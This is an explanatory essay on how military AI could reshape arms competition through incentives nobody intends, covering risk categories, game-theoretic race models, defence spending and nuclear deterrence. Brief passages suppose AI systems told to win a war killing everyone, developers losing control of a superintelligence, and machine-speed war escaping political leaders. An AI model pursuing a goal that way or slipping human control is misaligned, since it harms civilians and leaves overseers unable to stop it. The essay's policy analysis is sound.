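# Can unintended structural change from AI in arms competition be foreseen and reduced?

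## What is a structural change that nobody intends?

Structural change in arms competition is a lasting shift in the incentives and options that rival states, their armed forces and their suppliers face. It differs from a single decision, such as an order to attack, or a single event, such as a drone crash. Some structural changes are deliberate, such as those made by a treaty that bans a weapon. Others are emergent, meaning that they result from the interaction of many actors' choices and no actor planned them. The subject matters more now because armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer drones and propose courses of action, and each force watches how far its rivals have gone. A defence ministry usually has a sound reason of its own for buying such software, but when several ministries buy it, they can all end up with less time to decide in a crisis than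 any of them wanted.

### Misuse, accident and structure

The vocabulary for such shifts comes largely from AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized the then usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, as when a fraudster fakes a voice or a terrorist sends out a drone that finds its own target. An accident means that an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Each category suggests its own remedies. Governments can reduce misuse by restricting access and punishing offenders, and engineers can reduce accidents by making systems easier to interpret and less likely to fail in new conditions.

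Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. The chain of causes is often much longer, and policy could intervene at many earlier points. A technology can also raise the danger when it works exactly as designed and its users mean well, as some historians think railway timetables did in 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how technology and incentives shape behaviour. For example, analysts would ask whether a new system makes defensive preparations look like offensive ones, or makes a contest appear to be winner-take-all.

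Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach rests on two broader questions. One is how AI changes people's incentives. The example they considered best developed was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate (a second-strike force). If AI helped one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve AI. They left open how plausible this scenario is.

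The reverse question is how existing incentives change the way people build and use AI. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Better vision software would not have changed the pressures on those engineers. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they worked under a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

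Military planners face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected the US to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an edge by operating at machine speed. A side gains this speed advantage by letting machines decide or act faster while its rival keeps to human pace. In arms competition the two effects can reinforce each other. Software that shortens warning time gives governments a reason to automate their response, and automated responses shorten everyone's warning time further.

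Structure in this sense ranges from the balance between nuclear powers to the display on one officer's screen. A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes options or targets while a person formally decides. Its choice architecture is the way it presents the decision: the options shown, the default, the time allowed, and the effort needed to refuse.

### The one-actor test

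Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural danger to an avalanche. An investigator can look for what set the snow moving, but it may be more useful to find out why the slope had become so steep. This suggests asking whether the risk would remain if any one actor behaved differently. If one actor's restraint would have removed most of the danger, it makes sense to address that actor's motives or competence, but if the danger would have stayed about the same, the incentives deserve the attention.

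Dafoe also co-authored a newer definition from the AI company Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risks as harms that come from several people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's design. Under this definition, no human or AI intends the harm, and its causes build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

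If a general orders a drone attack on a town, the harm can be traced to his decision, because the town would probably have survived had he refused or had another general held the post. Now suppose two hostile states both guard their coasts with missile defences. One lets its software fire without waiting for an officer, in order to react faster, and the other does the same. A more cautious minister in either state could keep the officer's approval, but her defences would then be slower, and she or her successor would face pressure to catch up, both from her generals and from the rival's example. Neither state has ordered a war, but a false radar reading is now more dangerous in both countries.

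The test needs its separate condition about intent because if two governments both plan to attack a third, stopping either one leaves the danger in place, even though both intend it. The answer also depends on who counts as an actor. Replacing one minister may change little, while a whole state that credibly stepped back might calm a rival that had automated only out of fear. A finding that one actor makes no difference is less reliable in a contest between two powers, where each is half of the structure, than in a market with hundreds of firms.

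Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside. They write that each risk tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to provide. That leaves governments to deal with these risks, but governments are themselves the competitors in arms competition.

### A class of risk or a way of looking

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, find structure useful as a lens for examining any risk, including misuse and accidents, but don't treat "structural risk" as a separate kind of risk. On their view, the Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, but it also had structural causes. This means it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it compared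 with other measures. Clarke later wrote in a comment that sorting risks into categories is unnecessary and confusing. He said things go wrong through ill will, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural in the way that climate change is. He reasons that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept a little more risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He therefore objects to the term "misuse" because it wrongly implies that someone intends the harm, and to "accident" because it excuses developers who should have known better.

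Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push developers towards less caution. Another reader, Steven Byrnes, kept the word but agreed that the two-way division fails. He gave the example of a war in which two countries each tell a very capable AI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. This could happen without either side misusing its system or either system disobeying.

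Clarke and Whittlestone have the stronger argument about counting risks, because a risk with several causes does not fit naturally into a single category. Shah and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap. They list military AI as a setting where mistakes could cause severe harm, because competitive pressure might lead armed forces to deploy it despite the risks. Krueger's point about blame still holds. The dispute over categories matters less for arms competition than it seems to, because observers can look for a change in incentives without first deciding how to classify the resulting harm.

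### Unintended can still mean foreseen

The dispute over "accident" is about how much people knew, and criminal law has more precise terms for that. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the ranking that English and American lawyers use. The highest level is direct intent, where the result is the person's purpose. The second is oblique intent, which covers known side effects. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off, and in some cases this is enough for murder in English law. Recklessness and negligence rank lower. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's essay gave a five-level version with accident at the bottom.

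The right-hand column below applies the ladder to a hypothetical case in which an official cuts the time officers have to check a target, and a mistaken strike then widens a conflict.

| Level | State of mind | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The result is the purpose | Wants the conflict to widen |
| Oblique intent | The result is a side effect, and the person knows it is practically certain | Wants faster fire, and knows that a mistaken strike will follow and widen the conflict |
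| Recklessness | The person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it | Has read the warnings and signs anyway |
| Negligence | The person does not know of the risk but ought to | Never asked for the test results |
| Accident | Nobody could expect the person to know | Relied on thorough tests that missed a rare fault |

Saying that nobody intended a change rules out only the top row of the table. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition of intent makes it easy to classify unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Krueger put it more bluntly: "A known side-effect is not an accident." Courts have in some circumstances treated wilful blindness as knowledge, so deliberately avoiding knowledge of a side effect doesn't always excuse it.

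The ladder fits arms competition imperfectly, because lawyers built it for individual defendants. Oblique intent requires near-certainty about the result, and a state can seldom be certain of a result that depends on what its rivals do next. Recklessness is also hard to apply, though it seems a closer fit. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and a ministry will cite a rival's progress as its justification. Small risks also add up, as Ashton notes, when an automated system acts many times. If each action has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 200 actions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An officer who approves one of those actions may still be right that its own risk is acceptable.

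This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to foresee structural change. If most such changes sit in the middle rows of the table, somebody knew of the danger or could have found out, and early warning depends partly on reaching that person. In 2016, for example, while still deputy secretary, Work publicly asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster than human-led forces, even if those decisions were bad.

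### Arms competition, arms race and security dilemma

Work's question describes an arms competition, but whether it describes an arms race depends on definitions. In an arms competition, rivals develop or adopt military capability with each other in mind, whether or not spending surges. An arms race is the narrower case in which rivals increase their military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

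Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks that the term "security dilemma" fits military AI and that "arms race" does not. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) takes the idea of the security dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis and a qualification from Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, and the harm comes from how the rival responds. Glaser argues that a state sometimes does best to arm even though its rival will respond, while in other cases restraint or arms control would serve it better. A security dilemma may therefore include choices that governments make knowing how a rival will respond, and would make again.

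Scharre relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under this definition, two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars set a different threshold or give no number, but most definitions include unusually rapid growth.

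Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and capability, but he found that military AI did not meet the one about spending. His figures are now dated. An outside estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Such estimates are crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. But they would have to be far off to change the conclusion, since even doubling that $5 billion would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and still spoke of an "adoption competition".

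### The spending test in 2026

The latest worldwide figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), published in April, support his view for the two largest spenders. In 2025 Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 per cent after inflation, its largest rise in a decade but still below Wallace's line. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, mainly because Washington approved no new supplemental money for military aid to Ukraine. SIPRI's totals for 2016 to 2025 imply average growth of about 5.5 per cent a year for China and a little over 1 per cent for the United States.

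Europe comes closer to an arms race, though the cause is a land war and not AI. German military spending grew by 24 per cent in 2025 and Polish spending by 23 per cent. Russian spending rose by only 5.9 per cent, its slowest growth since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the two sides did not both increase spending sharply that year.

The American budget request for 2027 at first looks like a break with all this. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than this year's budget. Funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, a roughly 240-fold increase that anyone would call abnormal growth.

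However, much of the jump comes from accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers all of the department's unmanned efforts under coordinated oversight for the first time. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a slightly lower total of $53.6 billion, which includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion is labelled "collaborative autonomy". This is 0.3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion, though other AI spending is surely listed under other headings.

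The money is also far from certain. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, which lets Congress pass budget measures outside its yearly spending bills, and Breaking Defense (2026) found that most of the drone money did too. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that leading Republican appropriators had cast doubt on that plan by July. Lackey acknowledges that his employer, which sells AI planning software to the armed forces, has an interest in the outcome. Without reconciliation, the request shrinks to $1.15 trillion, roughly 9 per cent above this year's budget before adjusting for inflation.

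Congress has so far been less enthusiastic than the Pentagon about drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues for steady annual increases over "one-time infusions of cash". But in October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation as a one-time investment, and spoke of buying millions of attack drones in the coming years. If Congress granted the whole $1.5 trillion, American growth would easily pass Wallace's threshold. It would be a race only if China or another comparable rival also surged in response to the United States.

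Wallace's test measures how fast budgets grow, but a budget can stay level while what it buys changes. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed the department would give up some of its most sophisticated traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. SIPRI describes a shift already under way in Russia towards large numbers of cheaper weapons, with drones partly making up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Such an exchange need not raise total spending, but it changes what commanders can do and what their opponents must prepare for.

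## How do separate choices add up to an outcome nobody chose?

A simple game with players, choices and scores can model the two hostile states that guard their coasts with missile defences. Each state either stays at human pace, where an officer decides whether to fire, or moves to machine pace, where software fires and the officer learns of it afterwards. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the score of the state on the left first.

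| | Rival at human pace | Rival at machine pace |
|---|---|---|
| **State at human pace** | 3, 3 | 0, g |
| **State at machine pace** | g, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If both states operate at human pace, each gets 3, because they have time to check a radar reading in a crisis. If both operate at machine pace, each gets 1, because neither has an edge and a false reading can start a war. If only one automates, it gets g, the value of being the only side with fast machines, and its rival gets 0.

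At g = 2, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that automates alone drops from 3 to 2. Mutual automation is also stable, because a state that returns alone to human pace drops from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both states do better under mutual restraint, but they may still get stuck in mutual automation. Once g exceeds 3, automating is best whatever the rival does, because it earns g instead of 3 against a slow rival and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. In this case, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both states automate and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

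When g is below 3, the right choice depends on trust. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint then earns 3p on average, and automating earns gp + (1 − p), so restraint pays only if

p > 1/(4 − g).

A state needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival at g = 2, 67 per cent sure at g = 2.5 and 91 per cent sure at g = 2.9.

Now suppose each government is 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back, and a civilian firm that makes software for delivery drones finds a faster way to recognise objects. The method also works on missiles, so g rises. At g = 2.75 the required confidence reaches 80 per cent, and beyond that point both governments have reason to automate. Neither has changed its aims, bought anything or learned anything new about the other, and both still prefer mutual restraint to every other result. Each can also work out that its rival faces the same calculation.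 A rival that needs 91 per cent confidence before it will hold back is less likely to do so than one that needs 50 per cent, so each government's confidence in the other falls as the confidence it requires rises.

Governments act on their estimate of g, which may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when users think it works better than it does. If g is really 2 but suppliers' demonstrations persuade both ministries that it is 2.9, each will want to be 91 per cent sure of the other when 50 per cent would be enough.

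The 0 in the table is also open to doubt, since it makes being the only side at human pace the worst outcome. If officers make better decisions than software, or if the country can absorb a first blow, the slower state might get 1.5 instead. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, as long as g was below 3. The argument that competition forces states to automate therefore depends on two claims, that automating alone brings a large gain and that holding back alone is ruinous.

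### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Most recent work on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of catastrophe.

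The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival does not, before counting the shared danger, c. If c is larger than that gain, the countries are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes. This is the same division as between g above 3 and g below 3. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and x is 25 per cent, which makes the left side 2. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, both can hold back, and neither has a reason to accelerate alone. So despite its title, the study doesn't find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

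Abraham and colleagues assume that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing can't make anyone safer by slowing down. Mutual acceleration is therefore stable however large the danger is. They list this assumption among those that later work might change.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the prisoner's dilemma, at least for artificial superintelligence. An American government might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that the same beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything may go to war first, the developers may lose control of the system, and the race may undermine liberal democracy even in the country that wins. They call the situation a trust dilemma,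 in which both sides do better by cooperating if each can rely on the other. In terms of the table, they put g below 3.

Abraham and colleagues could accept that for a high enough c, so the disagreement is mostly about numbers. In military AI, those numbers differ from one use to the next, so a single verdict on "the AI race" would be a poor guide to particular uses. Software that sorts drone footage faster puts the world at little risk, so even a modest advantage could make its adoption a prisoner's dilemma. Software that helps decide whether to launch nuclear weapons creates such a large shared danger that the advantage of being first looks small by comparison.

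States also choose more than once, which should make restraint easier because each can punish the other later. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If it is unlikely to arrive soon, the steady returns from ordinary progress matter more than the prize for reaching AGI first, and restraint can last as long as those returns are higher when both sides hold back than when both race. Each side must also be able to detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, reaches a gloomier result. It starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation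 appear only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation. The two RAND models therefore lead to different conclusions about whether repetition helps. Such models are poor forecasts, but they are useful for identifying the assumption on which a conclusion depends.

### Competition in speed

The game treats the move to machine speed as a single step, but speed comes in degrees, and a state can always want more. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that, for now, people and machines deciding together would make the best decisions, and that the main advantage of machines alone is speed. A state could therefore hand decisions to software it knows has worse judgement, only because it fears a faster rival.

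Most military improvements help whatever the enemy does. A more accurate shell, for example, still wastes less ammunition. But a faster decision is valuable mainly because it comes before the enemy's. Suppose two commands each take ten minutes to answer an attack. One cuts this to two minutes and gains an eight-minute lead. When the other does the same, the lead disappears, and both have two minutes to think instead of ten. Each then has the same reason to cut its time again, to ten seconds. Scharre compares this to evolution, where predator and prey can both become faster without either gaining on the other.

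Armed forces already use automated defences on ships, bases and vehicles because some rockets and missiles arrive too quickly for a person to respond. Scharre worries that automation could spread to wider areas of war until the fighting moves faster than political leaders can follow. Leaders might then be unable to limit a war, or to end one when both sides want to stop. Some Chinese scholars have called this point a battlefield "singularity", and American writers have used "hyperwar". Trading programs have set off similar runaway events in financial markets, causing sudden crashes, and regulators now halt trading automatically if prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves.

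There are good reasons to doubt that the pursuit of speed will override every other concern. Commanders want forces that obey them, as Scharre acknowledges, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. Faster decisions also help little when deciding is not the slow part. If aircraft need three hours to reach a target, approving the mission forty seconds sooner changes almost nothing.

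These objections apply most strongly to large, slow decisions near the top of a command. They apply much less to an interceptor or a drone that has lost its radio link, where the only alternative to a machine's decision may be no decision. If the speed mechanism operates, it will probably do so through such cases, each with a good reason of its own. By the time a government asks whether it wants to fight at machine speed, many of the smaller decisions that feed into the large ones may already be automatic.

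### Cutting corners on testing

Competition can also get new systems into service faster. Scharre's best documented example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

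Armed forces tolerate more accident risk than most employers. Accidents caused nearly a third of all deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. Slow development doesn't protect them either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from concept to first deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight.

Neither case proves that foreign rivals cause corner-cutting, since the Osprey's deadline came from a domestic budget. Scharre claims that fear of a rival would add to existing pressures. The best-known attempt to estimate how much it would add is the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

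1. Each of n teams has an ability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.
5. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

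Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. If a team gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. It also runs an extra risk of disaster if it wins, and because it wins one time in n, that costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

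With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formula gives complete safety. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.4, a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although no team is inherently more reckless than before.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about each other and found that this could make the race more dangerous. The next table applies their formulas to two teams.

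| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins. When both abilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) allows safety of only 0.3 and leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know neither ability than when they know one or both. But the second row shows that making abilities public can be safer than keeping them secret when the rivals are less hostile.

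The result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes that rule to leave room for luck. In its model, the decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

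Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's abilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In their plotted example, which has strong enmity, public knowledge became riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) exceeded 6.

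The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are weaker than their mathematics. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and its leader boasted of mass-producing missiles. The researchers class the satellite race as a close contest held in the open, and the missile race as one in which the United States wrongly believed it was far behind because it lacked information. Their model predicts high risk in both cases, so neither can show whether openness or secrecy was to blame. The American missile build-up is also clearer evidence of haste and expense than of neglected safety.

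Both models fit military AI only partly, because they assume the race has a finish line. Scharre compares AI to electricity, which had countless uses and no point at which anyone won. If that comparison holds, a small lead in military software matters little, and letting rivals see more of each other's progress is more likely to calm them than to provoke them. The comparison fits less well for a weapon that might disarm an enemy in a single strike. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's systems can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. That case fits military AI better than the single-winner rule does, since all sides deploy their systems.

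Being behind doesn't always make a state reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal study of risky technology races, a lagging state waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, as long as it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile.

Formal models assume that players calculate correctly, but people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 participants behaved when playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five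 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent behaved no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position only just reached significance in one full analysis and missed it in another. The players risked only their own winnings and were not responsible for a country. Even so, the pattern resembles the two-state game at g below 3, where each state's best reply is to match its rival's restraint or recklessness.

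### Fear for second-strike forces

Nuclear deterrence makes it more dangerous to be slow or exposed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes several ways AI could weaken a state's confidence that its second-strike force would survive. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, while software combined their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers in near real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through. The US Office of Naval Research has already run a project, Task Force Ocean, to train software to outperform people at tracking tasks. A navy may want such tools only to protect its own ships, but a rival whose submarines carry its nuclear deterrent would see the same tools as a threat to those submarines.

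Fear can exceed the real danger, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If better software raises the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, the chance of finding all five rises to 59 per cent. A sane attacker would still hesitate at a 41 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. But the submarines' owner has good reason to be alarmed, because its chance of being able to retaliate has fallen from 97 per cent to 41. Real detection would not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine probably finds others of the same type, and this makes the owner's odds even worse.

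A worried nuclear power has several ways to respond, most of them dangerous for everyone. It can prepare to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or it can delegate launch authority to local commanders in advance. Faster conventional war increases the pressure to take such steps, because leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a careful decision about nuclear weapons. They may also want software to detect an attack sooner. Developers would have to train such software mostly on simulated data, because there have been few real nuclear attacks.

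Sceptics answer that this story assumes foolish governments. Armed forces want weapons that work, they test critical systems heavily, and an accidental nuclear launch is the outcome they most want to avoid. Extra risk could make them more careful with AI. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. These commitments address the fear of a machine that launches by itself, but they do less about warning time, because a president with only four minutes to approve a launch still counts as a human in the loop.

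*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, though it concedes that evidence so far is scarce. If that is right, AI that helps one state track submarines could lower its rival's confidence and lead the rival to take greater risks with AI in its own warning systems. The danger would then be greatest where a nuclear force is small or easy to find, which is not necessarily where the AI is most advanced. The sceptics' argument is convincing for a state with many submarines in deep water, but less so for one that fears losing its leaders and its few launchers in the first hour. The article considers that kind of state the most likely, in theory, to think about automating its early warning.

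### When competition leaves no choice

Speed, haste and nuclear fear all seem to leave governments with little freedom, which revives an old argument about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. Critics of that view used to say that technology only opens a door and that people decide whether to walk through. Allan Dafoe agreed that it only opens the door in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

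Dafoe's account depends on conditions that correspond to the doubtful numbers in the game. The technology must bring a real advantage, so g must actually be high, not just advertised as high. The advantage must also affect the groups that refuse the technology, so that holding back alone scores close to 0. A state with a secure second-strike force can decline many innovations and survive, but a small army facing a neighbour with better drones may not be able to.

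How much individual choices matter also depends on time and scale. Within one ministry over one year, people clearly choose to approve a contract, delay a test or keep an officer at the controls. Over several decades and dozens of states, those choices may matter less, because the states that chose badly have copied their rivals or lost wars to them. Both descriptions can be true of the same technology. But this selection needs wars or other harsh tests to show which choice was better. In a long peace, armed forces can believe in a useless system for years, or neglect a good one.

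The pressure to adopt new technology also varies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of world politics affects how hard states compete, and that competition affects how willing leaders are to speed up adoption, partly to keep other countries from attacking or coercing them. If Milner and Solstad are right, the competitive pressure Dafoe describes depends on how threatened states feel, which depends partly on what other governments do. A government could therefore reduce the pressure on its neighbour to automate by being less threatening.

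## Did earlier arms competitions produce such changes, and who saw them coming?

Models can show how separate choices might add up to an outcome nobody wanted, but we need historical evidence to tell whether anyone noticed in time. A warning counts as foresight here only if someone gave it before the event and explained how the harm would come about. General predictions of war do not count, because people made them in most decades.

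### Railway timetables before 1914

By 1914 the large European armies all planned to go to war by train. The National Archives describes how general staffs spent years perfecting their timetables because they believed the first power to mobilise could strike first and might win before its enemy was ready. Herrmann (2016) reports in *The Great War* that Germany sent about 3 million men and 850,000 horses west in 11,000 transports, and that for more than two weeks a train crossed one bridge in Cologne about every ten minutes.

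Railways made a neighbour's precautions more threatening. Germany's war plan relied on mobilising faster than Russia, so that the army could leave the eastern border lightly defended, defeat France and then turn east. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to divide its army and the plan would fail. Even defensive Russian preparations therefore gave German generals a reason to hurry, and when they hurried, the French and the Russians had reason to do the same. No government had intended this, as each had only wanted to mobilise faster than its rivals.

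*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes leaders who measured the danger of delay in days or hours. The French commander, Joffre, told his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. His German counterpart, Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Russian ministers seem to have hoped to mobilise in secret, but red posters announced the mobilisation, and the German ambassador brought one to their foreign ministry.

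Soldiers had understood the mechanism for decades. In 1892 the French general Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilise was to declare war, because it obliged the neighbour to do the same, and the tsar agreed. They treated this as a fact to plan around, and their two countries went on to approve a military convention under which both would mobilise if any member of the opposing alliance did.

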